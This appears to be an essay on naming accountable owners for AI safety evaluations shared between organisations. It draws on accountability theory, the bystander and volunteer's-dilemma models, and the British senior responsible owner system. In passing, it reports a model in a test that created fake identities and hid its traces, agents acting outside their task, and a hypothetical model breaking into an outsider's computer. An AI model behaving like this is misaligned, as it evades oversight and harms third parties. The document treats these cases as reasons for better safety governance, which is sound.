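# Accountable owners for AI safety projects shared between organisations

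## What an accountable owner is, and which AI safety projects need one

An accountable owner is the one named person who must explain the result of a piece of work and who bears consequences for it. The idea is old and fairly simple inside a single company or ministry, where the owner usually has a superior to answer to and staff who take instructions. But AI safety work increasingly involves several organisations that cannot give each other orders. For example, rival developers submit unreleased models to the same testers, and state institutes in different countries assess models together. These organisations can still name one person to answer for what they produce jointly, but how much this helps depends on what that person answers for, to whom, and with what powers.

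It makes most sense to appoint an accountable owner for a workstream, meaning a bounded piece of shared work with its own result, deadline and contributors, such as a joint evaluation of a model. "Making AI safe" is too broad to count as a workstream because nobody could say when it was finished or who had failed.

### Accountability in Bovens's sense

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrow enough to check against the facts, whereas people often use "accountability" as general praise for openness, efficiency or decent behaviour in office.

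Bovens splits accountability into seven conditions, all of which must hold: the actor has a relationship with a forum (1) and is obliged (2) to explain and justify (3) its own conduct (4), the forum can ask questions (5) and pass judgement (6), and the actor may face consequences (7). Several respectable practices don't meet all seven. A developer that posts its test results online is transparent, but it is not yet accountable if no particular body can question it about them. A ministry that consults the public before it acts is inviting participation. A superior who gives orders is exercising control, which is broader than accountability because it can happen entirely before anyone acts.

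Courts, parliaments, audit offices and individual superiors can all serve as forums, and so can a programme board. Under the University of Cambridge's *Terms of Reference* (2025) for its programme board, the board oversees each change programme's "senior responsible owner", a title borrowed from British government. The forum is often also a principal, a party on whose behalf the actor works, but some forums, such as courts, are not. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people whom a system has harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

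Some scholars would count reporting, debate and judgement as enough for accountability. Bovens insists that consequences must also be possible, even if none ever follow, because without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. He deliberately avoids the word "sanctions", because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but still gets wrongs put right, and because a forum can also reward. The forum does not have to deliver the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. A joint project would probably depend on a similar chain, since a committee drawn from several organisations can criticise an owner but normally only the owner's employer can dismiss them.

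More recent work on AI keeps the core of Bovens's account and makes some of its parts explicit. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, includes the standards against which the forum judges the actor and the process for calling the actor to explain. AI testing lacks agreed standards. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, but objected that its methods and those of its American counterpart were not standardised. A forum will struggle to conclude that an owner ran a test badly if its members do not agree on what a good test is.

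Accountability is also retrospective, according to Bovens. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes the same position, holding that most of the accounting happens afterwards even when a forum watches events as they unfold. People do anticipate the verdict and adjust their behaviour, which is much of the purpose of accountability. But someone still has to act at the time, for example by switching off a test network in January when the hearing is not until March.

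### Doing the work, answering for it, deciding and being liable

Calling someone "responsible" can mean any of four things. They may be doing a task. They may be accountable, meaning they must answer to a forum for how the task went. They may have authority, the recognised right to make a decision that binds others, including the right to stop work. Or they may be legally liable, meaning they can face damages, fines or prosecution.

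Writers define these terms differently. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "responsibility" for duties defined in advance and treats liability as part of accountability. When states take part in a project, it is more useful to keep liability separate. Bovens noted in 2007 that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and that Britain accepted criminal liability for local bodies but not for the organs of the state. Under such rules, the head of a state institute might have to justify a badly run test to a minister even though no prosecutor could charge the institute.

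All four can fall to different people or companies, as a small example shows. Suppose a developer hires a testing company to find out whether a new model can break into computers. An engineer at the testing company builds the network for the test and accidentally leaves a route open to the public internet, a kind of error that occurred in 2026. The engineer did the task, but the developer's head of safety, who commissioned the test, has to explain the failure to the developer's board. She had no authority to close the route, because the network belonged to the testing company and only its operations manager could shut it down. If the model damages a stranger's website, the contract and the law will determine which company faces the claim for compensation, and none of these three people may be liable. This kind of dependence is ordinary. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective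 right* points out that a developer that buys an evaluation relies largely on the evaluator's infrastructure, which it often cannot inspect.

Bovens's definition does not resolve the head of safety's awkward position. None of his seven conditions gives the actor power over anyone else, so a person can be fully accountable for work they cannot influence. The forum can question her, condemn her and end her career without improving the next test. The definition also concerns conduct, whereas the owner of a workstream has to explain a result. She could reasonably reply that her conduct was sound even though the result was bad, because she asked for an isolated network and received written assurance that she had one. A competent forum would want to hear that argument before judging her.

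Authority always covers some decisions and not others, so a statement that someone has authority is incomplete unless it specifies which decisions they can make. AISI, for example, can end its own experiments. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes researchers halting one exercise after about an hour, when a model had begun to create fake identities and hide its traces. But the institute does not approve or ban models, so it could not have stopped a developer from releasing that one.

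### Owners and coordinators

Many joint projects have a coordinator, who convenes the parties and tracks progress but cannot decide for them. This work is useful and often difficult, but a coordinator has different duties from an owner when things go wrong. If a report is late, the coordinator tells everyone, while the owner has to explain why it is late and what she did about it. If the parties disagree about whether to stop a test, the coordinator calls a meeting, while an owner with authority over stopping makes the decision and defends it later.

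A coordinator can also be accountable, but only for the coordinating. Bovens accepts that a forum may sensibly hold people to account for their part in a decision procedure. On that basis, a forum could fairly ask a coordinator whether the right people were on a call and had the data, but not why they reached the wrong answer. If the parties give someone the title of owner but only the powers of a coordinator, the project will appear to outsiders to have a responsible person even though nobody in it can make a final decision.

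### Which work is shared, and who shares it

Pre-release evaluations are the clearest case. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, test their models before launch. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Government institutes also work in pairs, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They also build tests with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

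Incident reporting is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable systems. The agencies ask these organisations to share information with government on incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Plans for common standards have moved faster. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says it would be modelled on the US self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's fuller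 account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned functions as support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and accreditation of auditors. The division of testing between the body and CAISI was still undecided.

Companies, charities or governments can also share research funding by paying into one grant programme. The question is then who answers for the choice of projects and for what the money produces.

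The groups that take part have quite different interests. Developers own the models and want to release them. Outside evaluators know how to test the models but need access to them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. State institutes have a public purpose and sometimes classified knowledge, but their budgets are very unequal. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. Ministries fund the institutes and answer to legislatures for the institutes' work.

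Plenty of safety work needs no joint owner. Much testing still takes place inside developers, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and an ordinary chain of command can cover it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduces the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six US companies signed in September 2026. Each company is to meet the accord's main milestones separately, so each can appoint its own owner for them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these milestones as an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. A contract between one developer and one evaluator falls in between, since the developer can at least put one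 person in charge of access. The need for a joint owner becomes pressing when a single result depends on several organisations and some decision about it cannot wait until they all agree.

### A test with six parties

In an invented example with these features, three competing developers, each about to release a new model, agree to a shared evaluation of how well the models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A contractor builds and runs the test systems. Two state institutes from different countries write some of the tasks and check the findings. All six organisations are due to sign one report before the first model goes on sale.

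None of the six organisations can command another. The developers are rivals, the institutes are not regulators and receive the models by agreement, and the contractor owes only the services it has promised. Accountable leaders usually rely on the power to command. In what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the head of an organisation takes the blame in front of outsiders and then holds subordinates to account, level by level. An owner of the six-party evaluation could take the blame in the same way, but the staff of at least five of the organisations would not work for hers, so she could not hold them to account as subordinates.

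Somebody still has to decide the scope: which versions of the models to test, which safeguards to switch off, which targets to test against, and which systems are off limits. The institutes may want different methods, and the developers cannot settle the matter among themselves, because a test loses much of its value once its subjects have seen the questions. FedScoop reports that Scale AI kept its chemistry questions out of circulation for that reason.

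Isolating the test systems is partly a technical matter and partly a trade-off that somebody has to own. Internet access makes a model behave more like a real attacker's tool, but it also lets the model reach real victims. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests after agents acted outside their task. AISI could make those changes on its own systems, but in the six-party evaluation the contractor controls the network, the institutes care most about realism, and a developer will be named in the headlines if its model escapes.

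Stopping a run is the decision that allows the least time for discussion. Each party can stop part of the run on its own. A developer can cut off its model, the contractor can shut down the servers, and an institute can withdraw its analysts. Restarting is harder because it takes everyone. The American practices of October 2026 advise organisations to start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. That is sensible advice for one organisation, but this project has six senior leaderships, three of which have a release date to meet.

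The participants must also agree on who learns what, and when. AISI usually shares the problems it finds with the developer, which tries to fix them. In a test shared by three rivals, a full report to all participants would reveal each company's weaknesses to its competitors. Governments have their own reasons to withhold information. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes a framework under which US developers would submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework's details. If a model in the shared test broke into an outsider's computer, that outsider would want a telephone call the same day. The six parties would need to agree beforehand who makes the call, and whether that person must first ask the other five.

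## Why shared responsibility often ends up with nobody

If a model in the six-party test broke into an outsider's computer, each of the six organisations might reasonably assume that another was better placed to phone the victim. Hours could pass without a call even though nobody had decided against making one. Philosophers have mostly studied why it is so hard to blame anyone afterwards, while psychologists and economists have studied why nobody acts. A named owner helps with both problems, though less than one might expect.

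### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, a test for blame that he considers common to a wide range of moral theories.

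Everyone in the six-party test could have an excuse under those criteria. Say an institute asks for internet access to make the exercise realistic, the contractor's engineer provides it, a developer switches off its model's safeguards, and the model damages a stranger's website. The engineer followed a client's instructions. The developer believed that the network was isolated. The institute's analyst only made a request, which was harmless until two other organisations acted on it. Each excuse has some merit, but together they leave the stranger with nobody to blame.

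Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* and added three more barriers to accountability. Developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, uses her four barriers to explain the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* revisits the same barriers for machine learning, where a developer often relies on data, software and even models from other firms. An owner of the six-party test would therefore depend on more than six organisations. If the contractor rented its servers from a cloud company, a fault at that company could spoil a result that the owner has to explain.

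Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that people can still be to blame, because many excuses weaken once we describe the failure more narrowly. No individual caused all the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but particular people ignored specific warnings. A manager can also be at fault without foreseeing the exact mistake, because some mistakes are so common that any competent manager guards against them. By that standard, the developer's ignorance is a poor excuse, because test networks do leak and the developer could have asked for proof that this one was isolated.

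Even so, the harm can be greater than anything the individuals could reasonably answer for. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill found identifiable mistakes at three companies (BP, Halliburton and Transocean), while several government agencies shared oversight and none had overall authority. The spill looks more like what Braham and van Hees would call "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, than a "responsibility void", where nobody is responsible for it.

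Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how the work is organised and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, we know whom to blame for the neglect, even when many other people contributed to the disaster. He admits that this increases the number of people involved. The engineer and the developer also remain responsible for their own mistakes, and Thompson would not want an owner to take the blame for them. He warns that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences and often cuts short the search for the people who actually contributed.

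### The bystander experiment

Psychologists became interested in shared responsibility after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which, according to the *New York Times*, 38 people had watched without intervening. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation. They put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student heard one, two or five recorded voices. One of the recorded speakers mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later appeared to have one. Only his microphone was on at that point, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

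| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups also insisted that the presence of others had not affected what they did. People can apparently hold back without noticing why, so the professional conscience of six partners may not be enough.

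The victim, however, needs only one person to help. Philpot (2020) points out that a lower chance of each individual intervening does not settle the chance that somebody does. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that somebody helps as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of bystanders and P is the chance that each one helps, assuming that they decide independently. With their percentages, this formula gives the victim an 85% chance of help by the end of the fit with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. But help comes later in the larger group. After 45 seconds, a single bystander would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. Such a delay hardly matters for a late report, but it matters a great deal when a model is attacking somebody's server.

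*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies from the 1960s to 2010 and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, except in certain dangerous emergencies. The groups in the 1968 experiment were small, and the students could not talk to each other. Darley and Latané thought that communication might counteract the effect. Partners in a joint test can call each other, so I would not expect the same percentages among them.

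A named owner should be in roughly the position of the lone bystander, who knows that help must come from her. The experiment did not test this directly. Being the only person who could help also did not guarantee action, since 15% of the lone bystanders had still not reported the fit by the time it ended.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with the same structure. Each of N parties decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit b. Anyone who acts loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. Each party would prefer somebody else to act, but would rather act itself than have nobody act.

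Let q be the probability that any given party waits. A party that acts gets b − c for certain. A party that waits gets b unless the other N − 1 parties all wait too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). If all the parties behave alike and sometimes act and sometimes wait, both choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. Hence:

- b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
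- The chance that all N parties wait is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the burden of acting, c, is a fifth of the benefit, b. With two parties, there is a 4% chance that neither acts. With six, each waits about 72% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 14.5%. That chance approaches 20% as the group grows. Each party's expected gain is b − c, the same as if it always acted itself, so on average it gains nothing from the other five.

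*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often even when only one of the volunteers, chosen by lot, has to do the job. If the parties can watch each other, the problem becomes one of delay, which *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses. Each party waits in the hope that another will act first, and the wait harms everyone.

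Naming an owner helps because the game also has N equilibria, one for each party, in which that party acts and the rest wait. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually cannot reach these without coordination, and naming an owner is an easy way to coordinate. The owner acts because b is larger than c, the others can safely leave the work to her, and no threat of punishment is needed. With six parties and the same b and c, naming an owner raises the total gain from 4.8b to 5.8b.

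But the appointment does not change anyone's costs or benefits. If the owner works for a developer that badly wants the run to finish, she could lose her job for stopping it. Her cost c would then exceed her benefit b, and she would wait like everyone else. She also needs the authority to stop the run, which every player in the game is assumed to have.

Naming an owner can even make things worse if she is unreliable. Suppose she misses 17% of alarms because she has no deputy to cover for her while she sleeps. The other five still do better by waiting, since each gets 0.83b on average from relying on her and 0.8b from acting. Nobody then responds to 17% of alarms, compared with 14.5% if the six had never named anyone. The owner's role therefore needs to include a deputy.

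### Why shared credit weakens effort

One volunteer can stop a test, but most of the work in a joint evaluation, such as writing good tasks and checking the results, needs sustained effort from everyone. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied teams whose members share their output and whose individual efforts nobody can observe. He showed that if the shares always add up to the whole output, no way of dividing it gets every member to put in the effort that would be best for the team.

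*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that covers any sharing rule, however irregular. At the best level of effort, the burden on any member of working slightly more equals the output that work adds. If she slacks slightly and output falls by one unit, she spares herself effort worth about one unit, so she must lose at least one unit of pay to be deterred. But nobody can tell who slacked. The rule must therefore take one unit from each of the N members, or N units in total, while the team has only one unit less to share. These amounts cannot match when the team has more than one member, so no sharing rule can deter every member from slacking.

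In a simple model, six parties who share output equally achieve only about 31% of the possible surplus. Suppose a party's effort a adds a to total output and costs that party a²/2. The surplus is largest when each party works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it produces, at a = 1. Six parties then produce 6 at a cost of 3, leaving a surplus of 3. With equal shares, each party keeps only a sixth of what it adds, so it chooses a = 1/6. Output falls to 1, costs fall to 1/12, and the surplus is 11/12. For N parties, the fraction of the possible surplus achieved is (2N − 1)/N², which is 75% for two.

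Naming an owner does not fix this by itself. If one of the six owns the entire result, she has the full incentive and chooses a = 1, but the other five have no reason to do anything. The surplus is then 1/2, or 17% of the maximum, which is worse than sharing equally. The same would happen if she alone took the blame, unless she had some way to get the others to work.

Holmstrom's solution is somebody outside the team who can withhold part of the output. In the example, she could promise each party 0.9 if output reaches 6 and nothing if it falls short. Doing the work costs each party 0.5, so each will do it if it expects the other five to do the same. If it expects them to slack, it will slack too, so the parties still need confidence in each other. The outsider would also gain more from a narrow failure than from success, because she would keep nearly 6 instead of 0.6. An owner with this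 power should therefore not be allowed to keep what she withholds. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such contracts do not generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk.

Better information about who did what can also help. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that distributes the whole output and still gets efficient effort, provided the contract can use some measure of effort, such as a ranking of the members. An owner could supply something like that ranking if they can inspect each party's work, but not if they see only the final report.

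### When the forum will not blame the innocent

Holmstrom's scheme punishes everyone for one member's failure, which many forums would refuse to do. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models what happens when they refuse. The principal sees only whether the team succeeded and strongly dislikes blaming anyone who was not at fault. Success requires one member to take charge and ask the others for help.

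If the whole team is formally responsible, each member who declines to take charge can point out that somebody else might still have done so. Only the last member with the chance to take charge is at fault, and the principal cannot tell who that was. In a team of six, any accusation has at most a one in six chance of being right, so the principal blames nobody. The members foresee this, so none of them takes charge, even though they could have coordinated.

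Formally naming one member as responsible solves the problem in this model, but only if the principal cannot blame anyone else. Otherwise the title has no force and the problem returns. The named member must also be able to get help from the others when she asks. If only one member can get that help, she is responsible in practice, whoever holds the formal title.

This is a theoretical result from a discussion paper, and the immunity it requires would be hard to arrange in a shared safety test, because each organisation can discipline its own staff and journalists can criticise anyone. It would also be wrong to excuse an engineer who ignored a warning. The parties might instead agree that their joint board will question only the owner about the overall result, while each employer judges its own people's work. Li and Schnedler's model does not show whether this partial protection would be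 enough.

### Cooperation without an owner

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research provides the strongest reason to doubt that shared work needs an owner. She studied communities that shared irrigation canals, pastures and fishing grounds. Many looked after these resources for generations without a private owner or orders from the state. They tended to succeed where it was clear who belonged, users helped write the rules, people could see who was breaking them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Some appointed guards, so even groups that governed themselves sometimes made particular people responsible for a task.

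The games above leave out most of this because the parties meet only once. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, credits David Hume with seeing that cooperation depends on how people value future benefits and on the size of the group. In the six-party example, suppose the parties share equally and all work fully, but return to low effort for good if anyone slacks. A party that slacks gains about 0.35 in that round and loses about 0.35 in every later one. It gains nothing overall if it expects at least one more round on average, which means at least a 50% chance after each round that the group will work together again. In this example, the threshold is the same for two parties as for six.

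*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) models teams with continuing relationships. It finds that they can achieve the best result if some members hold shares in the output and pay bonuses to their peers in proportion to those shares. A single owner is a special case of this arrangement. Glover finds that in repeated work, rewards based on joint results can lead colleagues to monitor each other.

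So Ostrom's objection is strongest when the same parties expect to keep working together, can see when someone has fallen short, and can safely wait until the next round to respond. Rival developers and state institutes probably expect to work together again, which should discourage them from submitting careless work. But they keep secrets from each other, and a contractor may leave after one project. The calculation above also assumes that everyone can measure the result exactly, but a poor evaluation may reflect bad luck or a hard problem, so the parties could punish someone who did nothing wrong.

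Some decisions also cannot wait for the next round. Excluding a careless partner from next year's evaluation does not help someone whose server the model is attacking tonight. The six parties could reasonably rely on reputation and mutual checking to keep their test questions good, and still name one person, with a deputy, to stop a run and call the victim.

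## Appointing a named person: the British senior responsible owner

For more than two decades, the British government has required its projects and programmes to have a named senior responsible owner (SRO), an official who is personally accountable for delivering the project. The SRO chairs the project's board, owns the business case (the document that justifies the spending) and must explain whether the project delivered the promised benefits. A full-time project director reports to the SRO and makes the day-to-day decisions. The government publishes the terms of its most important SRO appointments, including one that four ministries made together, so outsiders can check what powers each owner received.

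### Who makes the appointment

Selection of an SRO starts with the accounting officer. Every government organisation has one, usually its permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a ministry) or its chief executive. This person must be able to assure Parliament that the organisation manages public money properly. Accounting officers assess major projects for regularity (whether the organisation has the legal authority to act), propriety, value for money and feasibility (whether it can deliver). The accounting officer answers for a major project's money, and the SRO answers for its delivery.

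*Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026), a Government Project Delivery policy note (GPD-PN 01/26) in force since 1 April 2026, sorts projects into three tiers. The top tier is the Government Major Projects Portfolio. In March 2024 it contained 227 projects with a combined lifetime cost of £834 billion, according to *Lessons learned* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

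| Tier | Who appoints the SRO | Appointment letter | Whom the SRO answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Major Projects Portfolio | The accounting officer and the Government Head of Project Delivery, jointly | Compulsory and published | The accounting officer, ministers and, personally, Parliament |
| Departmental major projects (those outside the portfolio that need Treasury approval) | The accounting officer | Expected | The accounting officer, ministers and, personally, Parliament |
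| All other projects | The department, normally through its accounting officer | Optional | Senior managers in the department |

Personal accountability to Parliament now extends to the middle tier. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *The role of the senior responsible owner* (2023) had reserved it for the top tier. The authority oversaw major projects until the government merged it into the new National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA).

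Under the 2023 guidance, the SRO should also have enough time, experience of delivering projects, and a commitment to stay until completion or an agreed milestone. Contractors are ineligible. The SRO should normally already hold a leadership position, with control or influence over the part of the organisation that will receive the project's result.

That last preference explains where much of an SRO's power comes from. Someone who runs a ministry's payroll department can make its staff adopt a new payroll system because they work for her. The appointment gives her a duty to account for the system, but her authority over the staff comes from her existing job. When several organisations share a project, she can have that authority in only one of them.

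### What the letter contains

Under the 2023 guidance, the letter covers the SRO's objectives, her line of accountability and its start date, her time commitment, her tenure, and her reporting duties. It also records which decisions she can take and the limits on her authority, such as how much she can spend or how far she can let a deadline slip without permission. She can raise concerns with the accounting officer before signing, which is probably her best chance to ask for a missing power.

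The SRO of a top-tier project is presumed to work on it full-time. An SRO who works part-time should give the project at least half of her time until the government approves its full business case, unless there is a reason for less. Where possible, she should stay for the whole project. If she wants to leave early for another post in central government, she needs consent from outside her department.

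### Answering to Parliament

SROs of major projects can be called before select committees, the parliamentary committees that scrutinise government departments, to explain their own decisions and actions. They account for implementation, while the minister accounts for policy. For example, if a programme was set up to give several ministries the same payroll system, a committee could ask the SRO why the system was late, but the minister would have to explain why the ministries should share one.

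This division is harder to apply when a minister changes a project that is already under way. Rycroft and Smallwood (2022) dealt with that case in *Future Borders and Immigration System (FBIS) (Digitise) programme*, a letter to a Home Office SRO. If a committee asked him about a minister's intervention that affected the cost or timetable, he could disclose the advice he had given about it. This helps protect an owner who has been overruled, because the committee can find out who made the decision that caused the trouble.

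### Four ministries and one owner: the Synergy Programme

The Synergy Programme is replacing the personnel, finance and purchasing systems used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the Ministry of Justice, the Home Office and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. It also covers 98 smaller public bodies (DWP, *Synergy Programme*, 2026) and, in total, almost half the civil service.

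In March 2025, Schofield, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) appointed Dianne Jeans as senior responsible owner of the *Synergy Programme*. Four of the five signatories were the ministries' permanent secretaries, and the fifth was the head of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority. They described an appointment by four accounting officers as unique.

DWP leads the four ministries' programme, and Jeans reports to its sponsoring director general. Peter Schofield, DWP's permanent secretary and the programme's lead accounting officer, is above them, as is the Secretary of State. The other three permanent secretaries remain responsible for the programme's benefits in their own ministries and promise Jeans "support and challenge". She is to work full-time until the programme closes, which the signatories expected in 2028.

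Jeans can approve spending within DWP's limits and reschedule work within agreed controls. She cannot pause or end the programme, but can recommend that its board do so. She needs the board's authorisation to change the scope in ways that affect the programme's purpose or benefits. If she cannot resolve a problem, she can take it to the sponsoring director general, to a steering group of directors general and, if necessary, to a forum of the accounting officers.

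This gives her three advantages in the ministries outside DWP. First, their most senior officials have publicly committed to a common system and common ways of working, so a Home Office finance director who refused to cooperate would be defying their permanent secretary. Second, the signatories expected DWP to hold the money in a ring-fenced fund, so she should not have to ask each ministry for a contribution. Third, disputes can go to people who can give orders in all four ministries.

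But the letter gives her no power to instruct the other ministries' staff. The signatories expect her to "broker decisions" among the people involved, which is closer to a coordinator's job than an owner's. It is also unclear what would happen if the four accounting officers disagreed. The letter refers to a "single apex of control" through the principal accounting officer, which suggests that Schofield would make the final decision, but he cannot command the staff of the other three ministries. A serious dispute could go to ministers, who sit in the same Cabinet.

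Jeans's appointment letter was also late. Her appointment took effect on 6 January 2025, but the letter was dated 21 March, more than ten weeks later, and her personal accountability to Parliament began only then. A joint AI evaluation could be over in ten weeks, so its owner would need the terms of the appointment before starting.

It is too early to judge the result. In its *Synergy Programme accounting officer assessment, April 2026* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions attributes an early delay to two necessary changes to the plan and reports increased confidence in delivery, but it is assessing a programme it leads.

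### Two owners for one programme

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority says that nobody can share or delegate accountability, and it treats two people who formally share one job as a single owner. When several government organisations commit to delivering a project together, they still need one SRO and one accounting officer. If the money comes from several budgets, the four accounting officer tests determine which department should own the project, with particular attention to legal authority and the capability to deliver. The organisations should also agree how they will make decisions, approve changes and report progress, and who will be responsible for the benefits in each of them.

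The Home Office nevertheless appointed two joint SROs, Simon Bond and Philippa Rouse, for its programme to reform visas and border controls. Under Rycroft and Smallwood's letter of May 2022, Bond led the work on the border, and Rouse led the two other parts, which included visa sponsorship and digital proof of immigration status. Each was "first among equals" in their own area and provided cover for the other. They were "jointly and severally accountable" for any cost or benefit that could not be assigned to either side, so a committee could presumably have asked either of them to explain it in full.

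This arrangement is attractive because the programme still has an owner when one of them is away, but it is surprisingly hard to write down. According to the published letter to Bond, "Simon" will provide him with back-up. The letter also attributes a list of Rouse's benefits to the border work, which was Bond's. These look like copying errors and may never have caused any harm, but a committee that wanted to know who was accountable for what would have had to start with this document.

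The two also worked on one ministry's programme, and its permanent secretary could settle a dispute between them. Joint owners from two rival AI developers would have no common superior, so they could easily give the contractor incompatible instructions.

### Turnover, time and weak authority

Naming an owner is less useful if the owner keeps changing. Around 2016, Civil Service World's *NAO highlights continued turnover of major project leaders across government* reported that of the 73 projects that had been in the major projects portfolio since its creation, only four had kept the same SRO throughout. One project at the National Crime Agency had changed its SRO five times since September 2012. These figures are old, so they are weak evidence about turnover today, but they illustrate a limit on personal accountability. An SRO remains accountable for her own decisions after a project ends,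 but if six people have held the post in turn, it is hard to tell how far each is responsible for the final result, which is another case of the problem of many hands.

Some SROs also have too little time for the role. The UK Defence Journal's *MOD project leads often without project management experience* says that SROs of large defence projects are often part-time and without formal project management qualifications. Rycroft and Smallwood expected Bond to spend about 40% of his time on the borders programme. A part-time owner might manage a programme that lasts for years, particularly with a good project director, but would be a poor choice for an evaluation that may have to be stopped at any hour.

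Weak authority is harder to fix than either of these. Synergy is one of five clusters of ministries moving to shared systems under a single government strategy, and each cluster has its own SRO and accounting officer. Yet the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) found that the strategy as a whole had no clear owner with the power to deliver it. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the strategy, asks the clusters for monthly data but cannot make them send it accurately or on time. It regards joining as compulsory, but one cluster's plans assume that both the Treasury and the Department for Education will take part, and neither had firmly committed to join.

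Each cluster had an accountable owner, but that did not settle a conflict between the clusters and a programme outside them. The Cabinet Office was building a new central recruitment platform for the civil service while the clusters were buying their own systems with recruitment functions. Between 2023 and 2025, some clusters raised concerns and said they would rather use their own systems. The Cabinet Office did not reduce the scope of the central programme until October 2025, and it estimates the cost of this reset at between £26 million and £38 million.

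At a Public Accounts Committee hearing in May 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the MP Rupert Lowe asked who was in overall charge of shared services and who would be fired if they failed. Jerome Glass, the Cabinet Office official responsible for the strategy, had been in the post for about a month. He replied that someone was in charge of each cluster, and that the government had deliberately chosen this arrangement because one huge project would have been more likely to run into trouble. This is a reasonable defence of having five programmes, but it leaves unclear who should have resolved the conflict over the recruitment system. The committee's later report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, found that the Cabinet Office still did not have a grip on the strategy and that a lack of support from departments was hampering it.

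### Accountability without control

These cases support the objection that an SRO must answer for things she does not control. The University of Cambridge concedes this in its own version of the role.

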